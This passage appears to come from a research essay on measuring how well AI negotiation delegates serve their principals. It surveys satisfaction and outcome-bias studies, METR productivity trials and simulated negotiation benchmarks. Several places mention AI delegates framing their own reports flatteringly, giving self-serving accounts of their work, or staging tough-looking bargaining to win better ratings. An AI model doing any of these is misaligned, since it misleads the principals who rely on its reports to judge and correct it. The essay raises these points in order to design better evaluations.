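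If the spillover is real, an unassisted player's result in a game with delegates does not show what would have happened without them. Parallel runs can have the same problem, and Project Deal's did. A person might switch from Haiku to Opus between Runs B and C, but about half of the other participants switched models too. A comparison with an all-Opus run isolates the effect of that person's switch even less well, because all the Haiku agents are replaced at once. The table shows what Anthropic's estimates imply for an item's price if the effects of the two agents are additive.

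| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price compared with Haiku on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | same |
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

In a mixed run, about half of the buyers' agents used Opus, so a seller with Haiku would get prices averaging about $1.23 below the first row. In Run A, the same seller had Opus but so did every buyer, and prices would be $0.23 above the first row. The gap between the runs is therefore about $1.45, though having Opus instead of Haiku is worth $2.68 against the same buyers. Using an all-Opus run as the benchmark understates the disadvantage of having Haiku by nearly half.

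Interference probably affected the number of deals even more. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users in the same market. If none of those extra deals would have happened otherwise, giving Opus to the other half of the market should have added about 36 deals. But Run A, in which everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, compared with an average of 199 in the other three runs. This suggests Opus agents took many of their extra deals from Haiku agents, perhaps by reaching the same goods or buyers first. A person who switches to Opus may therefore gain about two deals, but probably fewer if everyone else switches too.

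A cleaner counterfactual for one principal would change only that principal's delegate and rerun the market. Both delegates would then face the same market conditions, as the theory requires. Averaging out the luck in each market would take many reruns, and doing this separately for 69 people would mean thousands of simulated markets. This would add only computing costs, since the participants would have to be interviewed only once.

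### Checking people's own estimates of what AI did for them

Satisfaction and preference are indirect measures of whether people know what a delegate did for them. Researchers can also ask people how much difference the AI made and compare their answers with the measured difference. Becker, Rush and colleagues did this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Their participants used AI to help write software, not to bargain, but the design would suit any delegate that people can temporarily do without.

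Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on their own software projects. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for it, and they reported how long the task took. At the end, they estimated how AI had affected their speed overall.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts beforehand | 24% less |
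| Developers' estimates afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The measured times came from the developers' own reports for each task, partly checked against screen recordings. The developers believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but the times they reported suggested that it had slowed them down. They may have remembered individual tasks quite accurately but misjudged how long those tasks would have taken without AI.

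The developers could, however, tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. A principal might similarly be able to tell good deals from bad ones without knowing how much the delegate contributed.

Random variation could explain why an individual developer misjudged the effect. Developers completed an average of about 15 tasks each, of very different sizes, so each would have struggled to detect a 19% difference. But random errors should go in both directions and partly cancel out across 16 people, and the average estimate was 39 percentage points too optimistic. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter. Lower effort is also a benefit, like the control that players valued in *Choose Your Agent*, but a study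 that measures only time leaves it out.

Collecting forecasts before the coin toss also let Becker and colleagues adjust for task difficulty. The tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, and the adjustment reduced the raw difference in times from 34% to 19%. Researchers studying AI negotiators could do the same by asking principals what price they expect before assigning them a delegate.

The slowdown occurred with the tools of early 2025 and is no guide to current ones. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first study. AI appeared to cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

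The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The study therefore lost many of the developers and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

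The same thing could happen in a trial that randomly denies people an AI negotiator. The more people value the delegate, the harder it is to learn how they would do without it, and those who agree to go without are likely to be those who value it least. Project Deal avoided this problem because participants only had to complete a survey for the comparison runs. But those runs compared one AI agent with another, and a simulation cannot easily show what participants would have achieved by haggling in person.

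METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR had expected a higher answer for speed, since people with AI also take on tasks that would not have been worth doing before. A principal whose delegate finds dozens of bargains might similarly overstate the delegate's value by counting the money saved on things they would never have bought.

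Respondents also estimated that AI had already increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in the first trial. The two groups did different work and answered different questions, so this does not prove that the respondents were wrong. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

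METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains and allowed for it. They may also have overcorrected, or do work in which AI helps less. If METR is right, learning how wrong other people were can change how people judge their own experience, even without data about themselves. A survey could test this by describing the earlier trial to a random half of respondents before asking all of them for an estimate.

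### Why seeing a better record may not be enough

People who are shown which of two delegates did better do not always choose that one. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether a statistical algorithm's or a human's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had first seen the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a human who forecast worse, even when they had seen it beat the human.

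Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. The record gave people accurate information about both forecasters, but it also showed them the algorithm's mistakes. Three years later, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Zhu and colleagues see the popularity of their advisor, whose proposals players could edit, as an example of the same preference.

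Later research suggests that the aversion is neither universal nor very strong. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, consumers responded 0.21 standard deviations more negatively to AI, a small effect. The effect depended heavily on context, and the researchers argue that it is changing quickly and often results from how studies are designed.

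In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) analysed 442 effect sizes and proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and the task does not need to be tailored to the individual. MIT Sloan, one researcher's business school, gives forecasting share prices as an example of a task for which people readily turn to AI. If Qin and colleagues are right, people may be happy to let an AI agent find the cheapest printer paper but prefer a person to negotiate their divorce, regardless of either delegate's record.

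Hiding who negotiated each deal matters most in studies that use a human broker's result as the benchmark for an AI delegate. If principals know which result came from the AI, their ratings will reflect their attitude to AI as well as the quality of the deal. To separate the two, a researcher can ask principals to rate both results without labels, then reveal who negotiated each and ask again. Project Deal's survey also hid the labels, so a general dislike of AI, or loyalty to the company's best model, could not have favoured either Opus or Haiku.

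Another difference is that a forecaster's mistakes become obvious as soon as the outcome is known, while a negotiator's usually stay hidden. The buyer who paid $90 for the desk has no reason to think anything went wrong until they see that another delegate paid $75. Showing people a benchmark may therefore expose an AI delegate's mistakes for the first time. If people are less forgiving of AI, its rating could then fall further than a human broker's would for the same $15 difference.

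## How comparisons change satisfaction and blame

A benchmark can change a principal's rating without making it more accurate. The buyer who paid $90 has good reason to think less of the delegate after learning that another delegate got the same desk for $75. But the buyer might react just as strongly to what a friend paid for a different desk. Researchers who study human negotiators have tested such reactions by randomly varying which comparison people see, and psychologists have run similar experiments on how people judge someone else's decision. None of these studies involved AI, but their designs need little adapting to test AI delegates.

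### One other buyer's price

In *What makes negotiators happy?*, Novemsky and Schweitzer (2004) had 354 students bargain in pairs over a used truck. Every buyer could get another truck for $5,500 and every seller had another buyer at $3,500, so all pairs had the same bargaining range. Afterwards the experimenter pretended to have forgotten a questionnaire and asked one pair in each session to announce its price. In some sessions that pair had settled at $5,500 (in one case $5,250), and in the others at $4,500. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with the outcome and with the process on 11-point scales, and the researchers added the two ratings.

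Buyers who heard the high price averaged 12.9, and buyers who heard the low one averaged 11.8. For sellers, the two averages were reversed. Both announcements were true, but a buyer who paid the average price of $4,746 would seem to have done $754 better than the high price and $246 worse than the low one.

This experiment is fairly weak evidence on its own. The differences in satisfaction are significant only on a one-sided test. The analysis also treats students as independent, although everyone in a session of about 20 pairs heard the same price. Three later experiments in the same paper found much clearer effects of another buyer's price.

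An announcement like this doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between delegates. If all the buyers bargain over the same truck, hearing $5,500 should raise their ratings by a similar amount and leave the order of the delegates unchanged. It could even improve the ranking if it replaced private expectations that differed between buyers. But it does harm calibration, because a 6 from a buyer who heard $5,500 doesn't mean the same as a 6 from one who heard $4,500. The ranking also becomes less reliable if one delegate's customers hear a different price from another's.

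People who hear no comparison seem to make one up. Novemsky and Schweitzer ran the truck exercise with another 188 students without giving them any comparison. The students predicted the price beforehand. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction, guessed the other side's reservation price, and guessed how their own results compared with those of others in the same role.

| Predictors of satisfaction | Variation explained, buyers | Variation explained, sellers |
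|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Price and the other side's guessed surplus | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Price and how far it beat the prediction | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Guess at how others in the same role did | 22.8% | 16.5% |

The guesses about other people's results explained the most, although the students had no information about those results. Some students may have guessed that they had done well because they already felt satisfied, but the first experiment suggests that people's beliefs about how well they did also affect their satisfaction.

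In this study, participants made their predictions in advance, and beating the prediction had a modest effect on buyers' satisfaction and no detectable effect on sellers'. Curhan and colleagues found a much stronger correlation between expectations and satisfaction, but their students recalled their expectations after the deal. Asking principals beforehand what they expect is still worthwhile, but their expectations may account for less of their satisfaction than the earlier correlation implies.

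### A friend's price and the seller's limit

A principal could learn how low the seller would have gone, as well as what another buyer paid. Novemsky and Schweitzer compared the effects of the two by asking 265 people at a train station to imagine buying an old coin for $80 when they had been willing to pay up to $110. Some versions added that a friend had just bought a very similar coin from a different seller, for either $100 or $60. Some added that the buyer's own seller would have accepted anything over $70, or anything over $30. The table shows how satisfied people said they would be, from 1 to 9.

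| | No friend's price | Friend paid $100 | Friend paid $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller's limit unknown** | 5.68 | 7.31 | 4.41 |
| **Seller's limit $70** | 4.73 | 6.63 | 4.17 |
| **Seller's limit $30** | 3.10 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Learning a friend's price could raise or lower people's satisfaction, while learning the seller's limit lowered it either way. The drop from 5.68 to 4.73 is not quite significant, however (p = 0.083). A buyer who pays $80 when the seller's limit is $70 has won three quarters of the bargaining range, yet people in that position seemed less satisfied than those who knew nothing about the seller.

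Another experiment, with 155 students, counts against the explanation that buyers felt bad about taking more than the seller did. It set the seller's limit at $50, $70 or $80, so the buyer won half, three quarters or all of the range. When the story did not give a friend's price, average satisfaction was 2.77, 5.36 and 6.04, respectively. People who disliked unequal deals would have been happiest with the even split, which scored lowest. Novemsky and Schweitzer conclude that hearing the limit draws attention to money the buyer could have saved.

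Those three averages suggest that disclosing the seller's limit helps people tell better deals from worse ones, but also lowers their ratings of even good deals. The coin cost $80 each time, so without the limit nobody could have distinguished a deal in which the buyer won half the range from one in which the buyer won all of it. When people knew the limit, their ratings rose with the share the buyer had won. A researcher should therefore compare delegates' ratings with one another after disclosure, and should not take a fall in one delegate's ratings as proof that it did badly.

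The reaction to the friend's price is partly sensible too, since a similar coin for $60 suggests that this one is worth less. But the effects remained when Novemsky and Schweitzer controlled for what people thought the coin was worth.

An independent valuation weakens the influence of one friend's price. In the last experiment, 202 airport passengers read a version of the coin story in which an expert appraised the coin, or one in which the queue was too long to get an appraisal.

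| Expert's appraisal | Friend paid less | Friend paid more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 5.94 | 2.63 |
| $120 | 5.80 | 7.41 | 1.61 |
| $45 | 2.68 | 3.09 | 0.41 |

The friend's price still affected ratings when the appraisal was high, but made no significant difference when the appraisal was low, perhaps partly because ratings near the bottom of the scale had little room to fall.

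Comparison prices affected satisfaction much more when people imagined buying coins than when they actually bargained. The friend's price moved satisfaction by over a third of the scale in the train station experiment, while the announced truck price moved it by about a twentieth. The truck buyers could base their ratings on up to 40 minutes of negotiation, whereas the coin buyers had only a paragraph to go on. A principal who receives a one-line message from an AI delegate is probably closer to the coin buyers' situation.

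Whoever chooses the comparison can also manipulate the rating. Novemsky and Schweitzer point out that a car dealer can pick a flattering example from many past sales, but has only one reservation price to reveal or conceal. The developer of a delegate with thousands of users could almost always find one who paid more than the user giving the rating.

### Reference points that add no information

Principals' ratings can also shift depending on whether they focus on their own targets or limits, even though they already know both. *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations* (Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler, 2002) found that negotiators who focused on their target price, the best outcome they could hope for, got better results but were less satisfied than those who focused on the worst price they would accept. Ranking the two groups by satisfaction would therefore have put the less successful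 group first. When the researchers reminded people of their worst acceptable price after the negotiation, those who had focused on their targets became more satisfied, and ratings matched outcomes again.

Schaerer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2019), in *Win-win in distributive negotiations*, found a similar effect on satisfaction with a single offer. They asked MBA students to imagine selling a flat with a target of $520,000 and a best alternative of $380,000, then receiving an offer of $450,000. On a scale from 1 to 7, average satisfaction with the offer was 3.30 among sellers who had been thinking about their target, 4.05 among those with no instructions, and 4.74 among those who had been thinking about their limit. In a later experiment with professional salespeople, the buyer produced the effect just by asking a question. Satisfaction averaged 5.02 when the buyer asked how the offer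 compared with the seller's fallback offer, and 4.31 when the buyer asked how it compared with the seller's target.

An AI delegate that writes its own report could do the same. "I got it for $90, which is $10 under your limit" will probably earn a better rating than "I got it for $90, but you were hoping for $70." A researcher can prevent this by summarizing every delegate's result in the same words.

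The buyer's question can also distort a supposedly objective benchmark. In an online version of the flat sale, sellers whose buyer asked about their minimum later said they would accept $433,900 on average, compared with $466,515 for sellers who received only the offer. So if a researcher asks for the reservation price after the delegate has reported, the report may inflate the calculated surplus. Recording the price before the delegate starts work is safer.

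Reminding people of their limit can make ratings more informative about whether a deal was better than no deal. In the final experiment by Schaerer and colleagues, people imagined selling a restaurant chain and received an offer of $7.5 million. Some already had an offer of $4.5 million from someone else, and others had one of $9.5 million.

| Buyer's question | Other offer $4.5m | Other offer $9.5m | Difference |
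|---|---|---|---|
| About the seller's ideal price | 4.46 | 1.77 | 2.69 |
| None | 5.05 | 2.04 | 3.01 |
| About the seller's minimum price | 5.45 | 1.54 | 3.91 |

With the reminder, sellers distinguished more sharply between offers worth taking and offers worth refusing. But they were rating opening offers, and the reminder would not help much in telling a delegate that pays $75 from one that pays $90, because both prices are below the desk buyer's limit of $100.

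### Alternatives that people imagine

The course of a negotiation can also make people think they could have got a better deal. Kray and Gelfand (2009), in *Relief versus Regret*, describe an experiment by Galinsky and other colleagues in which people imagined buying an Oriental rug. Some imagined the shopkeeper accepting their first offer at once, while others imagined haggling before agreeing on the same price. People whose first offer was accepted were less satisfied, and their thoughts about how they could have done better accounted for the difference.

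Such disappointment is reasonable, because a seller who says yes immediately would probably have accepted a lower price. But it gives delegates an incentive to haggle for show. If a developer selects delegates by how satisfied users are, a delegate that reports twelve rounds of tough bargaining may beat one that reached the same price in a single message.

Some people welcome a quick deal. Kray and Gelfand had 34 students imagine agreeing on a salary of $50,000, either by having their first request accepted or after 20 minutes of concessions. Women reported more relief when the employer accepted at once (5.33 against 4.00 out of 7), while men's relief did not differ significantly between the two scenarios. The sample was tiny, and relief is not the same as satisfaction. A principal who delegates to an AI has already avoided the bargaining, so they may regret a quick deal without feeling this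 relief.

Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When More is Less* describes work by Charles Naquin in which people negotiated over either four issues or eight. Those with eight issues created more value but were less satisfied, because they thought more about what they might have done differently. Ow, O'Neill and Naquin (2014) found in *Computer-Aided Tools in Negotiation* that even a simple computer aid for tracking the issues reduced thoughts about better possible outcomes.

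Ratings from a simple purchase and a complicated lease are therefore hard to compare, even if both delegates did equally well. A delegate may also be rated lower for being candid, because listing every combination of rent, deposit and lease length it considered gives its principal more to regret than reporting only the final terms.

Sometimes the course of a negotiation pushes ratings in the right direction, so that people rate worse deals lower. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues combined 374 effects from 90 studies. Negotiators whose counterpart opened with an ambitious offer tended to get worse deals and reported subjective value 0.40 standard deviations lower. Subjective value is the kind of feeling that the Subjective Value Inventory measures. But in two further experiments, the researchers traced this drop to anger at the offer.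 A principal who never sees the opening offer has no such reason for anger and may be content with the worse deal.

### Judging a decision by its result

A principal deciding whether to keep a delegate has to judge its decisions as well as its deals. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a set of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, although 8% of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

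The students had all the relevant information the physician had, including the 8% risk, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from its result. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. In the paper's other experiments, results also affected how competent people thought the decision-maker was and how willing they were to let that person decide for them.

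*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people in a preregistered study. The effect of outcomes on evaluations of the decision was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. It was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count, though that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Asking principals to ignore luck is therefore unlikely to be enough.

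Differences in study design may explain part of the increase. Each student in the original study saw the same decision succeed and fail, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it. In the replication, each person saw only one result, as someone with an AI delegate normally does.

People also judge a decision by how the rejected option turned out. When Baron and Hershey described monetary gambles, participants judged the decision more favorably if the rejected gamble turned out badly than if it turned out well. Suppose a delegate can buy the desk for $90 today or bid for a similar one at an auction tomorrow, and it buys today. Its principal will probably think it chose badly if the auction closes at $70 and chose well if the auction closes at $110, even though the delegate knew the same things in both cases. The principal might never have heard about the auction without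 a benchmark, so disclosing the alternative's price can create blame as well as correct it.

### When the result is fair evidence

Blaming a delegate for a bad result can still be reasonable. Baron and Hershey's students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, but a principal usually knows much less than the delegate, and the result provides some of the missing information. Suppose half of all delegates are careful, and careful ones get a good price 60% of the time while careless ones get one 30% of the time. After a bad price, the chance that the delegate was careless rises from 50% to 64%.

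Baron and Hershey accept this reasoning. They note that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, and that results deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. They add that punishing worse consequences more harshly can make sense as a general rule, because the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent someone was. In Holmström's theory, too, a principal who cannot see effort does best by rewarding results that indicate it. A principal who drops a delegate after one bad price may therefore be following a sensible policy, even if that delegate was unlucky.

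The argument fails once the principal can see what the delegate did. If a reliable log shows that the delegate was careful, the 64% drops to zero whatever the price was. A benchmark should therefore come with a record of what the delegate knew when it acted, such as which offers were open and what it had learned about the seller. This record should come from the log, because the delegate's own account may be self-serving. Principals who won't read a log could instead be given a process score of the kind researchers now compute for AI agents.

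A researcher can also test why principals blame a delegate for a bad result by showing half of them only the result and the other half both the result and the full record. If ratings still differ between good and bad results among those who saw the record, outcome bias is the likely reason. If ratings differ only among those who didn't see it, they were probably using the result to infer what the record would have shown.

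### One alternative or many

People are more likely to make these mistakes when they see only one alternative result, because that result may be lucky. Only one seller in five would accept the take-it-or-leave-it offer of $60 described earlier. If the buyer who paid $90 sees only one successful $60 offer, the delegate appears to have wasted $30. If the buyer sees ten typical attempts, two end at $60 and eight end with no desk, so paying $90 looks like the better choice. Ten alternatives would mislead the buyer just as badly as one if the display left out the failures.

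The desk model from the theory section shows how much the number of alternatives matters, and how much having the same seller in each one matters. The table gives the correlation between the delegate's contribution to one deal and the deal's outcome after subtracting the benchmark. Without a benchmark, the correlation is 0.16.

| Benchmark | Same seller | Different, unrelated sellers |
|---|---|---|
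| One other delegate's result | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Average of ten other delegates' results | 0.67 | 0.15 |

One friend's price from an unrelated seller makes the judgment worse than no comparison, and ten such prices only make it as good as it was with none. A principal who knows nothing about prices could still learn from those ten whether $90 is normal for a desk, but the model doesn't include this benefit.

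None of these experiments compared showing a single alternative with showing a whole distribution, so the case for showing many alternatives rests mainly on arithmetic. Project Deal showed each participant four results but did not vary the number. Researchers could test this directly in a simulated market by showing principals no alternative, one drawn at random, or ten from the same seller, and then checking how closely each group's ratings followed the delegates' known performance. A single alternative might well change ratings the most while improving their accuracy the least.

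## Benchmarks computed in simulated negotiations

In a simulated negotiation, researchers choose both sides' limits, so they can calculate exactly how good each deal was. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, tests AI delegates this way on buying a product and scheduling a meeting.

### Scoring the deal

The main score, *Outcome Optimality*, is the share of the available value that the delegate captures for its principal. For a purchase, this is the buyer's surplus divided by the width of the bargaining range. A price of $100 for the desk would score 0 and a price of $60 would score 1, so the purchase at $90 again scores 0.25. A delegate that paid the same seller $75 would score 0.625.

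In the scheduling task, each time slot has a value to the user between 0 and 1, and the other party has the opposite preferences. Suppose three slots are free in both calendars and are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the user. The middle slot scores (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 0.57.

Shares make deals of different sizes comparable but don't show how much money was at stake. A score of 0.25 means the buyer missed out on $30 for the desk, but it would mean $3,000 for a car with a bargaining range of $4,000. A principal can be much less satisfied with the car deal without being inconsistent.

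### Scoring the delegate's effort

A delegate that accepts the first offer can still score well if that offer is good. Microsoft therefore adds a second score, *Due Diligence*, for how the delegate carried out the task. It compares each decision with what a "reasonable agent" would have done in the same situation. The reasonable agent is a fixed set of rules: gather the relevant information before acting, open with a position that favours the principal, and concede only after better options have run out. A delegate that matches these rules at six of eight decision points scores 0.75.

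Microsoft then divides both scores at 0.5, which gives four categories.

| | Due Diligence below 0.5 | Due Diligence 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome Optimality 0.5 or above** | Lucky | Robust |
| **Outcome Optimality below 0.5** | Negligent | Ineffective |

The desk deal scored 0.25, so its delegate was either negligent or ineffective. The buyer can't tell which from the price.

These labels can be wrong about individual deals. The delegate described earlier offered $90 because four in five sellers would refuse less. That was the best decision available, but the delegate would be labeled ineffective if the seller's limit turned out to be $60. Microsoft takes this label, given to diligent delegates with poor outcomes, to mean that the delegate has a gap in its abilities. A very good negotiator whose methods differ from the rules could also be labeled lucky.

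### What Microsoft found

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as delegates. The other party was always Gemini 3 Flash, so that every delegate faced an equally tough opponent. The opponent made the first proposal, which in the purchase task was always above the buyer's limit. Each negotiation lasted at most ten rounds.

All four models completed nearly every task, but in the purchases their Outcome Optimality was at or near zero, meaning that they paid about the most the buyer was willing to pay. A user with a $100 limit would get the desk for about $100, staying within budget but gaining almost nothing from the purchase.

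The four models got similar prices but differed in Due Diligence. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of the purchases, neither gathering information nor arguing for its user. The other three models were ineffective in roughly 90%, meaning they bargained properly but still got poor prices. If users had rated all four models similarly, this would not have shown that users were insensitive to price, because the prices hardly differed.

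The models did better at scheduling, where they were robust in more than half of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90%. Telling the delegates to consult every source and push for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's Outcome Optimality by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in purchases, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

### Comparing a delegate with a simple formula

Outcome Optimality measures a deal against the seller's limit, which no delegate could count on reaching. *TERMS-Bench* adds more realistic reference points. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* that the benchmark's counterpart is a program with fixed rules for making and accepting offers. A language model only puts the program's decisions into words. The researchers therefore know the counterpart's limit and how it would respond to any offer.

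Thirteen AI models and three simple formulas each took part in the same 1,800 negotiations. Each formula moves its offer a fixed percentage of the remaining distance towards its limit. A buyer with a limit of $100 who has offered $50 and concedes 30% each time would next offer $65, then $75.50.

The score, *surplus efficiency*, is calculated like Outcome Optimality but counts a missed deal as zero. It therefore equals the fraction of possible deals the delegate made, multiplied by its average share of the bargaining range in those deals.

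| Delegate | Possible deals made | Average share of range | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Formula conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Formula conceding 10% | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 |
| Formula conceding 1% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

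A formula like this is a useful minimum standard. An average share of 0.387 corresponds to a price of about $85 for the desk, so the delegate that paid $90 did worse than the best formula typically would. One deal is weak evidence, but if a delegate can't beat the formula over hundreds of deals, its intelligence isn't improving the results.

GPT-4o-mini scored low mainly because it failed to make deals, since those it did make were about as good as the best formula's. A company that asks users to rate only completed deals would miss most of what was wrong with it. In a business version of the test, Zhang and colleagues measured lost profit across all scenarios where a profit was possible, including those where the delegate walked away. GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of the possible profit, compared with 50% for the best formula and 29% for Claude Opus 4.6.

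Because the counterpart follows known rules, Zhang and colleagues could also calculate the best possible strategy against it. Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 76% of what that strategy would earn. To find out what caused the gap, they reran the negotiations and gave the model more information. Correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and bargaining stance closed 18% of the gap, and the actual values closed another 53%. The remaining 29% was due to the model not making the best use of this information. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even when it was given the actual values.

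These reruns distinguish between kinds of skill and the effect of unavoidable uncertainty. They don't measure fidelity, because none of the models had a reason to favour the other side.

### Regret calculated from later opportunities

Another kind of benchmark measures whether each decision was the best one, given what happened later. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a chip-trading game like the one in *Choose Your Agent*. They then replayed the games from the same starting positions, replacing the people with AI models and with a statistical program written for the game.

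In games with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. The statistical program achieved between 74% and 80%, depending on the number of colours.

People and GPT-4o had similar totals but traded very differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and the other players, which were also GPT-4o, usually accepted. This generosity can't be seen in a total for the whole group, because what one player gives away another receives. Similarly, the desk sale creates $40 of surplus whether the buyer pays $60 or $100. A benchmark for a delegate therefore has to count only its own principal's share.

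To examine individual decisions, Qian and colleagues looked at what happened later in each game and put decisions into three categories:

- **No regret:** no better opportunity came up later.
- **Forced regret:** a better opportunity came up, but an earlier decision prevented the player from taking it. One player valued blue chips at $0.30 and red ones at $0.10, and gained $1.80 by swapping nine red for nine blue. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left.
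- **Unforced regret:** the player could have taken a better option but didn't. Another player refused two green chips worth $1.00 in exchange for three blue ones worth $0.90, and never made up the lost $0.10.

GPT-4o had high rates of forced regret because it committed its chips early. But a single case of forced regret is weak evidence of a mistake. The player who took the $1.80 didn't know a better offer was coming, so blaming them for accepting would be outcome bias. A high rate over many games is stronger evidence, because a delegate that keeps committing too early will keep missing better offers. The method also assumes that later offers would have been the same if the player had decided differently, which may not be true.

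Qian and colleagues also asked the human players how satisfied they were. People captured a smaller share of the possible surplus in games with more colours, but their satisfaction did not differ significantly. This doesn't prove that they failed to notice the smaller share, because those games also had more money to gain in total. Comparing each player's satisfaction with that player's own surplus would have been more informative.

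### The cheapest option per kilogram

When a delegate buys from a shop with fixed prices, researchers can check whether it chose the best available product without knowing the seller's limit. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University did this in a 2026 working paper on a simulated shop called Tool-Lab. According to Market Business News, eight AI models had to choose between coffee products and request each piece of information, such as price or package weight, separately.

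| Goal | Free information | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

The table shows how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight. When the goal was vague and information was expensive, they often didn't ask about package weight. A user might then receive a 250-gram bag for $9 and never learn that 500 grams cost $14.

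The 29% may not be a failure, because the lowest unit price is a fair benchmark only if the user wanted the cheapest coffee and finding it was worth the cost. A user with a vague goal may care more about taste, and spending $10 to save a few dollars on coffee would be a bad decision.

### Scores based on what people like

A score that considers only price misses other things that buyers care about, such as whether they got the right product. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tried to fix this by fitting a score to human preferences. MERIT adds up three parts:

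- **Consumer surplus** is the buyer's share of the range between the seller's cost and the most the buyer would pay.
- **Negotiation power** is how far the price fell from the seller's opening price, as a share of the distance from that price to the seller's cost.
- **Acquisition ratio** is how similar the product is to the one the buyer wanted, judged by comparing numerical representations of their descriptions.

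The researchers set the weights by showing 180 online participants pairs of negotiations between AI models and asking which was better. The resulting weights were 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10. MERIT predicted people's choices better than profit alone did. It scored 0.80 and profit scored 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This makes MERIT risky as a check on satisfaction. Suppose the desk's seller has costs of $60 and opens at $120. The $90 deal scores 0.25 for consumer surplus, 0.5 for negotiation power and 1 for getting the right desk, for a MERIT score of about 1.8. If the same seller opens at $180 and settles for $90, negotiation power rises to 0.75 and MERIT to about 2.0. The buyer is no better off, but the score rises as much as it would have for a $5.50 discount.

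Principals may well be happier with $90 after an opening price of $180. If a researcher found that satisfaction rose with MERIT, this might only mean that large discounts impress both principals and the participants in Oh and colleagues' study. MERIT is better suited to predicting what will please people than to checking whether they have good reason to be pleased. To check that, a researcher can report the surplus and the product match separately, without weights based on human preferences.

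### When the delegate reports its own results

In most of these tests, the principal plays no part in the negotiation, but real principals may give instructions along the way and approve the final deal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied this situation with a test called PRESENT. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight AI models.

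In one condition, the delegate received a written description of the user's preferences and then negotiated alone. In the other, GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, who could answer the delegate's questions and whose approval was required for any deal. This simulated user saw its conversation with the delegate but not the negotiation.

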